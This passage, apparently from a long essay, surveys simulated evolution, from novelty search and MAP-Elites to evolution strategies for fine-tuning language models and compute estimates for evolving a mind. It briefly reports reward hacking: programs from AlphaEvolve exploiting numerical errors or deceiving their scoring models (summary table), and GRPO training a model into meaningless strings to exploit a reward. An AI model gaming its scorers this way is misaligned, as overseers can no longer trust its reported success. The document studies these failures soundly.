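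Other researchers have found a similar pattern. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes a maze so deceptive that rewarding progress failed in all 100 runs. Novelty search solved it 48 times. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that differs from predictions based on recent generations, solved it 67 times. Dead ends are easy to build into a maze, but novelty search also did better when Lehman and Stanley tested it on a simulated two-legged robot, producing controllers that walked significantly further than those evolved for walking.

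### When novelty search fails

Novelty search works in a closed maze partly because a robot can end up in only a limited number of places. A population that keeps reaching new ones will eventually reach the goal, and it has to learn to get round walls to do so. To test this, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, so that robots could leave the maze for the empty space outside. Every new spot there counted as novel, although robots learned nothing about the maze by reaching it. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. The ordinary rule did no better, succeeding in 2 of 100.

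The description of behaviour matters too. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. A dead end and a point on the correct route could look identical if they were equally far from the goal. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares did much less damage. Novelty search still found solutions, though it needed about 117,000 tests on average. Recording 200 positions along each robot's path, instead of only the last one, made no significant difference.

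So novelty search still requires the experimenter to know something about the problem. Instead of judging which designs are better, the experimenter has to judge which differences matter. This is easy for a maze, where location clearly matters. It's much less obvious how to describe the behaviour of a program that is supposed to reason. Somebody also has to recognise the solution when it appears, because a robot gets no extra novelty score for reaching the goal.

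### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search has no reason to improve a behaviour once it has found it. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail, looks for designs that are both varied and good. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some features of interest, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges gives a grid of cells, one of them for tall and heavy robots, another for short and light ones, and so on. The program then works as follows:

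1. Test some random designs and put each one in the cell that matches its features, keeping only the best in each cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, and copy its design with changes.
3. Measure the copy's performance and features.
4. Put the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or if the copy outperforms the design already there.
5. Repeat from step 2.

A slow, heavy robot competes only with other heavy robots, so a fast, light one can't eliminate it. This helps with deception, because the slow robot may have descendants that move into another cell and do very well there. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of four of their best designs and found that the lineages had often crossed many parts of the grid.

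Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to decide whether certain patterns appeared on both halves of an eight-pixel "retina". They compared it with a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search that also rewards performance, giving each method 20 runs and the same number of tests. MAP-Elites filled more cells than the other methods, and with better networks. It also found better single networks than the conventional algorithm, even though that algorithm selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments.

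In another project, Antoine Cully and colleagues used the method to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground, and the program looked for the fastest gait in every cell. When the real robot was damaged, it could try gaits from this collection and, in less than two minutes, find one that still worked. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the researchers had assumed that the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touched the ground would stay empty. MAP-Elites filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

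The method needs many tests because it has to search for a good design in every cell. Six features with five ranges each already give 5^6, or 15,625, cells. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge this problem in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* and propose a version that needs fewer tests, based on the idea that the best designs of different kinds share much of their genotype. People still have to choose the features. MAP-Elites will discard a useful stepping stone if it shares a cell with something that performs better.

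### Evolution without a target

Natural selection has no list of features and no goal. Researchers in artificial life have tried to imitate this with open-ended evolution, which is meant to keep producing new forms without a fixed target. The best-known early attempt is Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray wrote around 1990. He put a hand-written, self-copying program into a computer's memory, let the copies mutate, and made them compete for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved, which were shorter programs that had lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's. Hosts evolved immunity, and new parasites got round it. In *Digital Evolution*, Christoph Adami, who went on to develop Avida, calls Tierra a proof of concept because it showed that computer programs can evolve.

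Tierra did not keep this up. Lehman and Stanley write that it and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty. In PolyWorld, simulated animals in a two-dimensional landscape began to flock and forage without being programmed to, but innovation eventually seemed to slow. A later system called Geb passed a statistical test for open-endedness, yet produced nothing like the diversity or complexity of living things.

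Some biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould, have argued that complexity rises mainly by drift. Life can't get simpler than the simplest viable cell, but it can always get more complicated, so random change will occasionally produce something more complex. Lehman and Stanley cite this view in support of searching for novelty. The Avida experiment suggests that drift alone is not a reliable source of complexity. When only EQU earned a reward, selection still favoured fast copying, which tends to keep programs short.

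Other organisms can supply the selection pressure that an experimenter would otherwise have to provide. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* studies this in Avida. When two populations evolve against each other, each one's improvements create new problems for the other. But Lehman and Stanley note that such contests often settle into mediocre stalemates or fall into cycles, and sometimes one side gets so far ahead that the other gains nothing from small improvements.

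### Programs that begin to copy themselves

Tierra and Avida each started with a hand-written program that copied itself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked whether self-copying could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in an extended version of a very simple programming language. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, and separated the halves. Because the instructions could overwrite any part of the joined program, each program could change itself and its partner.

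The experiments had no fitness function, but self-copying programs still took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. A program that reliably overwrites its partner with a copy of itself will spread, so selection begins as soon as one appears. None appeared during the experiments with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. People can write a self-copying program in SUBLEQ by hand, but it has to be much longer.

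Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report that the dynamics went on getting more complex after self-copying began. Their measure of complexity needs careful reading, however. For a soup of n bytes it is

$$H-\frac{K}{n}$$

where H is the average information per byte, judging by how often each byte value occurs, and K is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, which they estimated by compressing it. Random noise scores about zero because it can't be compressed. A soup full of copies of one program scores high because a compressor can store the program once. The measure is therefore good at detecting a takeover, but a high value doesn't mean that the programs are becoming more complicated.

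In 2026 a team that included two of the same researchers reconsidered how much the interactions had contributed. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a new test that could recognise a self-copying program as soon as it appeared, whether or not it spread. They compared the soup with simply generating random programs:

| Method | Average number of programs tested before one could copy itself |
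|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random programs, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it makes the program more likely to start copying at the right distance, exactly one program-length away. So the soup does better than completely random guessing, but much worse than random guessing that uses some knowledge of the language. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had already found self-copying programs in Lisp by random search.

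Knierim and colleagues also prevented copied fragments from combining into larger ones beyond a set limit. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over. They therefore needed interaction to spread, but the first one could arise without it. This weakens the idea that the soup gradually assembles a replicator from simpler parts, as the populations in Avida assembled EQU.

### Tasks that evolve along with their solvers

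POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves the tasks as well as the designs. Each task is an obstacle course for a simulated two-legged walker, and each course has its own controller. The program mutates courses to make new ones, and keeps those that are unlike earlier courses and neither too easy nor too hard for the existing controllers. It also tests controllers on one another's courses, and replaces a course's controller when another does better. POET solved some courses that were so hard that training a controller on them from scratch failed. The other courses served as intermediate steps, as the simpler functions did in Avida, but the researchers didn't have to choose them.

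People chose the kinds of obstacle, such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, which limits how different the courses can become. A 2020 follow-up counted the new courses that the system both created and solved. Growth in that count slowed in the original version but continued for longer in an improved version that could generate more varied ground. The more recent Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps earlier designs as stepping stones, but its tests don't evolve.

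None of these systems has kept producing complexity as life on Earth has. Even the most sophisticated evolutionary algorithms, including those meant to encourage variety, "run out of steam pretty fast", according to an essay published by O'Reilly. The simulated worlds may be too simple, the runs may be too short, or the method may lack something. Nobody has yet run an experiment that could distinguish between these explanations.

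### What people supplied

Every working design, from the clocks to AlphaEvolve's programs, depended on people choosing the parts, the encoding or the test conditions as well as the score. People also often had to step in when something went wrong.

| Artefact | What was simulated | What was scored | What people supplied | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdk007's clocks | Connections between clock parts, without full physics | Pendulums, gear speeds and hands, according to readers of the code | Gears, hands, springs, ratchets and target periods | The staged credit may have guided the clocks towards their final form |
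| Silva and Colombini's clocks | Solid parts moving under gravity in two dimensions | Long or regular cycles, later also collisions | Gears, beams, anchors and pins | A jammed gear scored well, and no clock got beyond pendulums and loose moving parts |
| Thompson's tone detector | Nothing; it ran on a real chip | Difference in average output between two tones | The chip, and a score adjusted so that a plain wire earned nothing | It became unreliable outside a ten-degree temperature range |
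| Layzell's oscillators | Nothing; they ran on a real circuit board | Strength, steadiness and frequency of the output | Transistors and programmable switches | Some circuits picked up radio signals instead of oscillating |
| ST5 antenna | Radio waves from a bent wire | Gain, and at times reflected power | The number of arms, the size limits and the encoding | A new orbit ruled out the four-armed layout |
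| Schwefel and Klockgether's nozzle | Nothing; they built and tested each one | Thrust | Conical segments and a fixed throat width | A larger nozzle would have needed new experiments |
| Wu and Tseng's beam | Bending under a load | Stiffness | The grid, the load and the amount of material | A gradient method did slightly better with 60 calculations instead of 19,800 |
| Sims's creatures | Jointed blocks on land and in simplified water | Speed, jumping height or approach to a light | An encoding that could repeat limbs along with their circuits | Some early swimmers gained free energy by twitching, which exploited calculation errors |
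| Lipson and Pollack's robots | Slow movement as a series of stable poses | Distance travelled | Bars, joints, motors and artificial neurons | Two of the three slipped, and covered less than 40% of the simulated distance |
| Jakobi's maze controller | Straight corridors, with unreliable details varied at random | Distance and a correct turn | The choice of what to model and what to vary | Nothing in 60 real trials, but the method needs someone to know what matters |
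| AlphaEvolve's programs | Depends on the task; for data centres, past workloads | The results of running each program | A trained language model, a starting program and an evaluator | Some programs exploited numerical errors or deceived the models that scored them |

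## Neural networks found by selection instead of gradient training

Neural networks controlled many of the evolved robots, including the ones that novelty search bred to get through mazes. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. Engineers nearly always find the weights by gradient training, but selection can find them too, as well as the wiring or the rule by which the network learns. Researchers call this neuroevolution. Because the brain is also a network, neuroevolution is the branch of simulated evolution most relevant to whether a mind could be evolved.

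### Evolving the wiring

Weights are the easiest part to evolve, because the genotype can be a plain list of numbers. Wiring is harder, mainly because of crossover. Suppose one parent has three units that do jobs A, B and C, and the other has the same units in the order C, B, A. A child that takes its first two units from the first parent and its third from the second gets A, B and A, so no unit does job C.

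NEAT, the method behind the maze robots, avoids this by recording the origin of each connection. Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT in 2002. The genotype lists the network's connections, each with a number identifying the mutation that first created it. During crossover, the program lines up connections with the same number, since they have a common origin and probably do similar work.

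In NEAT, a mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or put a new unit in the middle of an existing connection. In the last case, the connection into the new unit gets a weight of 1 and the connection out of it gets the old weight, so the network behaves much as it did before. New wiring still often lowers a network's score until the weights adapt, just as a robot's new body does badly with its old controller. NEAT therefore groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species, which gives new wiring some time to improve.

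NEAT has mostly produced small networks. For large ones, researchers usually fix the wiring and search only for the weights.

### Moving towards the copies that scored well

The usual way to do this takes its name from Rechenberg and Schwefel's evolution strategies, but it no longer keeps the better of parent and child. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made n copies of a network, added random noise to all the weights of each copy, and scored them. They then moved the original network according to

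$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

Here θ is the list of weights, ε_i is the random perturbation of copy i, σ sets the size of the perturbations, F_i is that copy's score, and α sets the step size. Perturbations with high scores count for more in the sum.

A network with two weights shows how this works. Let σ be 0.1, and suppose that four copies score as follows:

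| Perturbation (first weight, second weight) | Score |
|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 5 |
| (+1, −1) | 7 |
| (−1, +1) | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | 3 |

Multiplying each perturbation by its score and adding the results gives (8, −4), and dividing by nσ, or 0.4, gives (20, −10). So the first weight should go up and the second should go down by half as much, whereas the best copy had changed both by the same amount. The update did better than adopting the best copy because it also used the other copies' scores, and in this simple case it equals the gradient exactly.

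### Games and walking in 2017

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on problems usually approached with reinforcement learning. They gave every computer the same random numbers, so each one could work out the others' random changes to the network and had to send only its scores. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which never happened with the reinforcement-learning method used for comparison.

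Researchers also used evolution to train networks on 51 Atari video games, taking about an hour per game on 720 processors. Evolution beat the published results of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on 23 games and did worse on 28. On most games it needed between 3 and 10 times as much play to match A3C, although each frame took less computing.

In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Felipe Such and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which estimates no gradient, to evolve networks with over four million weights that did well on Atari games and humanoid walking. At the time, these were the largest networks anyone had evolved with a traditional evolutionary algorithm. Gradient-trained language models now have thousands of times as many weights.

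### The comparison for a billion weights

Gradient training usually needs far less computing than evolution because it gets more information from each calculation. The computer runs the network forwards, from input to score, then works backwards through every layer to find the effect of every weight on the score at once. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward run. An evolutionary trial skips the backward pass but produces only the score.

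In a network with a billion weights, computing an exact gradient takes about as much work as three forward runs, while testing the weights one at a time would take a billion runs.

Changing all the weights at random doesn't avoid this cost. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, give the error of a gradient estimated from n random perturbations, each tried in both directions. If g is the true gradient, ĝ the estimate and d the number of weights, then for small perturbations

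$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat g-g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\approx\frac{d-1}{n}$$

With a billion weights and 30 perturbations this is about 33 million, so the error is nearly 5,800 times as long as the gradient. The program has to take tiny steps, or the error will do more harm than the gradient does good. If the score curves equally in every direction, the best possible step makes on average

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{d-1}{n}}$$

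of the progress of an exact gradient step, or about one part in 33 million. Each of these steps takes 60 forward runs. Matching one gradient step therefore takes about 2 billion runs, or some 670 million times as much computing. Using more perturbations makes each step better but also more expensive, so it doesn't help.

The comparison between gradient training and selection assumes that the gradient can be calculated. If a language model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, the reward can't be differentiated through the words the model generated. Reinforcement learning then also has to estimate the gradient from samples, so its advantage over selection is much smaller.

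### Why thirty trials can be enough

Thirty perturbations can improve a network with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used that number in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to fine-tune language models (adjust them after their main training) with between 0.5 and 8 billion weights. Earlier experiments had often used 10,000 perturbations or more on networks of a few million weights.

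The likely explanation is that the number of weights is the wrong number to put into the formula. Salimans and colleagues had pointed out that if you give a simple model every input twice, it has twice as many weights but the problem is no harder. The difficulty depends on how many directions of change in the weights affect the score. If only 1,000 do, then 1,000 replaces a billion in the formula, and evolution needs about 700 times as much computing as an exact gradient instead of 670 million times.

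*Neural Thickets* (2026) reviews evidence that fine-tuning often succeeds even when confined to a small random subset of directions. One group taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. The paper also proposes that many slight variations of a large pretrained model are better at particular tasks, so random changes to the weights often find one. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the paper's gains but doubt its explanation. They left the weights alone and added random biases to the model's output, which worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. The gains could therefore come from generating varied answers and then selecting or voting among them. This objection applies less to Qiu's results, which came from a single model whose improvements accumulated over many steps.

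Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) examined these steps in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*. For long stretches of training, all 30 copies scored worse than the original model, yet the original kept improving. The two-weight example shows how this is possible, since the update would be the same if the unperturbed network had scored 10. With billions of weights, all random perturbations have almost the same length. Moving that far from a good position lowers every copy's score by about the same amount, and the remaining differences show which directions are better.

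Most of the movement is still wasted. In a simplified model, Dailey and colleagues calculate that for every unit an update moves along the gradient, it moves

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

units sideways, where N is the number of copies. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, that is about 15,000. They also tried following only the best of the 30 copies, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model improved, but clearly less than when all the copies contributed.

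This makes the method an odd kind of evolution. No copy survives, and the best copy can be worse than its parent. The method works more like a very noisy estimate of the gradient than like the selection that produced the clocks or the antenna, so its successes are weaker evidence about selection than a reader might expect from its name. The genetic algorithm that Such's group used is a better example of selection, but it has worked only on much smaller networks.

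### Fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Qiu and colleagues tested seven models on Countdown, a puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Evolution raised accuracy by 36 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They tuned GRPO separately for each model but used the same evolution settings for all seven.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with two of the same models and got a different result. For Qiu's group, the table gives the better of two GRPO settings:

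| Model | Experimenters | Evolution | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

On the Llama model, evolution did about equally well in both experiments, but GRPO did far better in the second. The large advantage Qiu reported for evolution may therefore be largely due to weak GRPO runs, though the two groups' tests may also have differed. Abdi and colleagues added three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons overall, mostly by a few points.

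They also found that evolution made a model worse at tasks it wasn't being trained on. The Qwen model's Countdown score had nearly stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its score on an unrelated common-sense test kept falling, to about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the common-sense score stayed stable. After 500 steps, evolution had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. The sideways movement that Dailey's group calculated would explain the decline, because changing the weights in a direction that doesn't affect Countdown may still have a large effect on other tasks. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this drift makes direct evolution of large models ineffective and unstable. It proposes searching a much smaller space, built from directions already known to reduce the error.

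Qiu and colleagues report that evolution was less prone than GRPO to exploiting flaws in the reward, an advantage that may last. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes trained it to produce strings of meaningless symbols unless they penalised it for straying from the original model. Evolution never did this, even without a penalty. They suggest that evolution favours weights that still score well when changed slightly, and that exploits rarely survive such changes. The ST5 group had used a similar idea when it tested its antennas with slightly wrong bends.

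The number of copies needed depends on the score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had succeeded with a single pair of copies when the score was finely graded, while scores that only mark answers right or wrong seemed to need about 30. Part of the problem is the common practice of rescaling every batch of scores to the same spread. With only two copies, this turns any difference into +1 and −1, so a tiny difference due to luck counts as much as a real improvement.

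### Attempts to pretrain a language model

Making thousands of copies of a large model is expensive, even before anyone scores them. Most of a network's weights sit in large grids, and perturbing a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 takes nearly 17 million random numbers per copy. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, found a cheaper way, which they call EGGROLL. In its simplest form, each perturbation is a column of numbers a multiplied by a row bᵀ, which takes only 8,192. If W is the grid and x its input, then

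$$(W+\sigma ab^{T})x=Wx+\sigma a\,(b^{T}x)$$

The computer can calculate Wx for many copies in one efficient operation, and the term added for each copy takes very little extra computation. This made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster when there were many copies. Although each perturbation is very restricted, the sum of many is not. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that for a grid 4,096 wide, the shortcut adds only about 0.1% to the random error, at least where the score changes linearly with the weights.

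With EGGROLL, Sarkar and colleagues raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, from 13% to 30%. But that model had already learned from a huge amount of text through gradient training. Pretraining, which starts from random weights, is a much harder test for evolution.

Researchers have also used selection to train a small network, restricted to whole numbers, to predict the next character of a text. The usual measure is bits of uncertainty per character, and lower is better. With about a million copies per step, the network reached 3.40 bits, while a gradient-trained network of the same depth and width reached 3.58. But evolution used about 180 times as many hours of computing, and the gradient-trained network used plain gradient descent, not the better versions that engineers normally use for such networks. Both scores are poor, since large language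 models usually get below 1 bit.

Chaubard and colleagues reduced the error in the estimate by splitting the network into parts that learn separately, each with its own score. If the network is split in half, for example, each score is used to adjust only half as many weights. With 8.44 million weights in total, the split network reached about 2.5 bits per byte, compared with 2.9 to 3.0 for undivided networks and 3.2 for their own version of EGGROLL, all with similar amounts of computing. They still used an exact gradient for the output layer. Other researchers have used a related method to pretrain GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model from 2019.

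*EA4LLM* (2025) makes the largest claim. It describes evolutionary "pretraining" of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, and reports that their error fell steadily and that the larger models needed less than a quarter of the usual memory. But a falling error doesn't show that a model is competitive, and *EA4LLM* says that evolution may learn less from each example than gradient methods do. So nobody appears to have pretrained a competitive language model this way.

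### Evolving the rule by which a network learns

Evolution may have a better chance if it searches for a learning rule instead of the weights themselves. A rule a few lines long can set a billion weights. Natural selection must have relied on something similar, because the human genome has about three billion letters, too few to list the strengths of the brain's connections, which number in the tens of trillions or more.

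In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues used a system called AutoML-Zero to evolve learning algorithms. Each candidate consisted of three short programs: one to set up its memory, one to make predictions, and one to learn from each example. All three started empty. Mutations inserted, removed or changed instructions, which were basic mathematical operations. The system scored each candidate by training it on small image-classification tasks and measuring its accuracy on new images.

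Evolution first produced simple linear models, and later a small neural network that learned by gradient descent. Further refinements included some that people had also invented, such as averaging the weights over the course of training. The system had no built-in definition of a gradient, so this is good evidence that blind mutation and selection can produce a learning rule. But Real's group chose the instructions, the tasks and the division into three programs. The tasks were also small enough to test an enormous number of candidates, which would be impossible if each one had to train a large language model.

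Selection found gradient training. This suggests that the two methods fit together well, with selection slowly changing the learning rule while the rule quickly adjusts the weights.

In 2019, Jeff Clune proposed using algorithms to search for everything in AI systems that people now design by hand. His AI-generating algorithms would search jointly for a network's architecture, its learning algorithm, and the environments in which it learns. He argued that learned parts of AI systems tend to outperform hand-designed ones once there is enough computing power, and that natural evolution shows such a process can produce general intelligence. The search need not be evolutionary at every level, and individual networks could still learn by gradient descent.

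NEAT evolves architectures, AutoML-Zero evolves learning algorithms, and POET evolves environments. Combining the three approaches is much harder, because every candidate must finish learning before it can be scored. If learning takes a day on one computer, a modest run of 1,000 generations with 1,000 candidates each takes a million computer-days. The search would also need a score that measures intelligence across new environments. Nobody has yet built a broadly capable system this way.

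### How general the results have been

The networks that selection has produced without a gradient-trained starting point have all been narrow. Salimans and colleagues trained a separate network for each Atari game, so a network that had learned Pong could not play anything else. NEAT's robots could get through mazes, and POET's walkers could cross rough ground. Text prediction is potentially a much more general task, but the networks evolved for it from scratch are still small and predict badly. The only general systems in these experiments were the fine-tuned language models, which owed nearly all their abilities to gradient training on human writing.

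## How much computing it would take to evolve a mind

Nobody has evolved a general mind from scratch, but natural selection has produced at least one kind without a plan or gradients. Some philosophers and AI researchers infer that people will be able to produce one too. Others have tried to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat natural selection's search. The best-known estimate is about 200 trillion times the computing used for the largest AI training run with a published figure in 2025.

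### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec has argued since 1976 that evolution shows that human-level AI is achievable. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes his comparison with flight. Birds, bats and insects proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people built aircraft, and Moravec thought that intelligent animals should likewise make us confident that we will soon build intelligent machines.

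The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into two premises in 2010:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Nearly all the doubt concerns the second premise. Flying animals show that flight is possible, but people watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

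Shulman and Bostrom split the argument in two, according to whether engineers would copy evolution's method. Their "argument from problem difficulty" leaves the method open:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution managed this, the task is "non-hard" for an evolutionary process.
3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine that matches human intelligence.
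4. If engineers don't find it extremely difficult, they will probably succeed fairly soon.

They regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. By "non-hard" they mean that small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life also develop intelligence. The second premise is difficult to test because every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence arose on its own planet, however rarely that happens (an observation selection effect).

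The third premise depends on how inventive engineers are, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that too much optimism about engineers would make evolution irrelevant, because sufficiently clever engineers could solve even problems that blind selection could not.

The "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps the first two premises but replaces the other two with the assumption that we will soon be able to run evolutionary algorithms with as much total optimising power as natural selection had, and to finish within a human timescale. We could then expect similar results, including human-level intelligence. This approach would require an enormous computer, but no understanding of how minds work.

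### Counting neurons

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a computer's speed in FLOPS, operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom begin their estimate of the FLOPS needed to repeat evolution by leaving out most of the history of life. Computers run on electricity, so a simulation doesn't have to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. If evolution's important discoveries are in the structure of nervous systems, the relevant period is less than a billion years.

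They count neurons rather than animals because scoring the candidates usually takes more computing than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm. To score a creature's intelligence, the program would plausibly have to simulate its brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

There are about 10^19 insects in the world. Shulman and Bostrom give each of them the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is deliberately generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Before agriculture, humans accounted for less than a ten-millionth of this total, since there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each.

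To get through a billion years in one year, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. If simulating one neuron in real time takes c FLOPS, the computer needs

$$10^{25}\times 10^{9}\times c = 10^{34}\,c\ \text{FLOPS}$$

The value of c depends on how much detail the model of a neuron includes:

| Model | FLOPS per neuron (c) | Speed needed for a one-year run (FLOPS) | Total computing (FLOP) |
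|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons treated together | as few as 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | up to 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS. The top follows from their inputs, but the bottom is a thousand times too low. A figure of 10^31 would require simulating each neuron with only one operation every 17 minutes, and all the models they list need more than that.

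The error affects how long the wait would be. When the paper was written, the fastest supercomputer, the Japanese K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, getting from 10^16 to the printed low end of 10^31 would take 100 years, so the paper's statement that another century of such progress would not be enough was borderline. With 10^34, the wait is about 120 years and the statement is clearly right. At the high end, the wait is nearly 190 years.

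### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computing needed to train it by comparison with six biological quantities, which she called anchors. One was the computing a person's brain does while they grow up. The largest, the evolution anchor, was the computing done by all animal brains since the first neurons.

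Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), set out her calculation. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 FLOPS, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over roughly a billion years, or 10^16 seconds in her rounded figures, this gives

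$$10^{21}\times 10^{4}\times 10^{16}=10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is within a factor of about three of the lowest total in the table, but the agreement is partly luck. A nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figure is about 33 FLOPS per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons would need 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times Cotra's total. The two estimates agree only because their different assumptions about the number of neurons and the computing each one needs roughly cancel out.

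### The gap, and why it isn't a countdown

As of September 2025, the largest training run with a published estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The low-end estimate of 3 × 10^41 is 6 × 10^14 times as much. If the largest run grew fivefold every year, the gap would close in

$$\frac{\log(6\times 10^{14})}{\log 5}\approx 21\ \text{years}$$

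Newer models have probably used more computing than Grok 4, but starting from a run ten times as large would save only 17 months.

The growth rate matters more. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander uses Epoch's figure of 3.6-fold growth a year, which would stretch the 21 years to about 27. But no such rate could last that long, because it comes from larger budgets and longer runs as well as cheaper chips. If chips improved tenfold every 6.7 years, the pace Shulman and Bostrom gave, they would be about 1,400 times better after 21 years, and almost all of the remaining factor of 4 × 10^11 would have to come from spending. A run that costs one million dollars today would then cost several thousand times the world's annual output.

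Energy is just as restrictive. Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 3 × 10^41 FLOP would take 3 × 10^29 joules. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year, so the calculation would use 75,000 years of that sunlight. The figure of 21 years therefore only shows how large the gap is. Closing it would require much more efficient computers, a search that needs much less computation, or both.

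### How much cheaper than nature a search could be

There are good reasons to expect the search to take less computing. Natural selection was not directed toward intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which this slowed things down. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so a smarter animal may leave fewer offspring. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against constantly evolving parasites. The same lethal mutations keep recurring, and natural selection can't use the results of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one.

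An engineer could avoid much of this. She could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder, and intervene when a population gets stuck. She might also be able to judge a brain from a short test instead of simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom say that the savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Whether the search is feasible depends on which is right. Cutting the low-end total by 5 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^36 FLOP, which is still 6 billion times the computing used to train Grok 4. Cutting it by 10 leaves 60,000 times as much as Grok 4's training used. The total would have to fall by nearly 15 orders of magnitude to match that training run.

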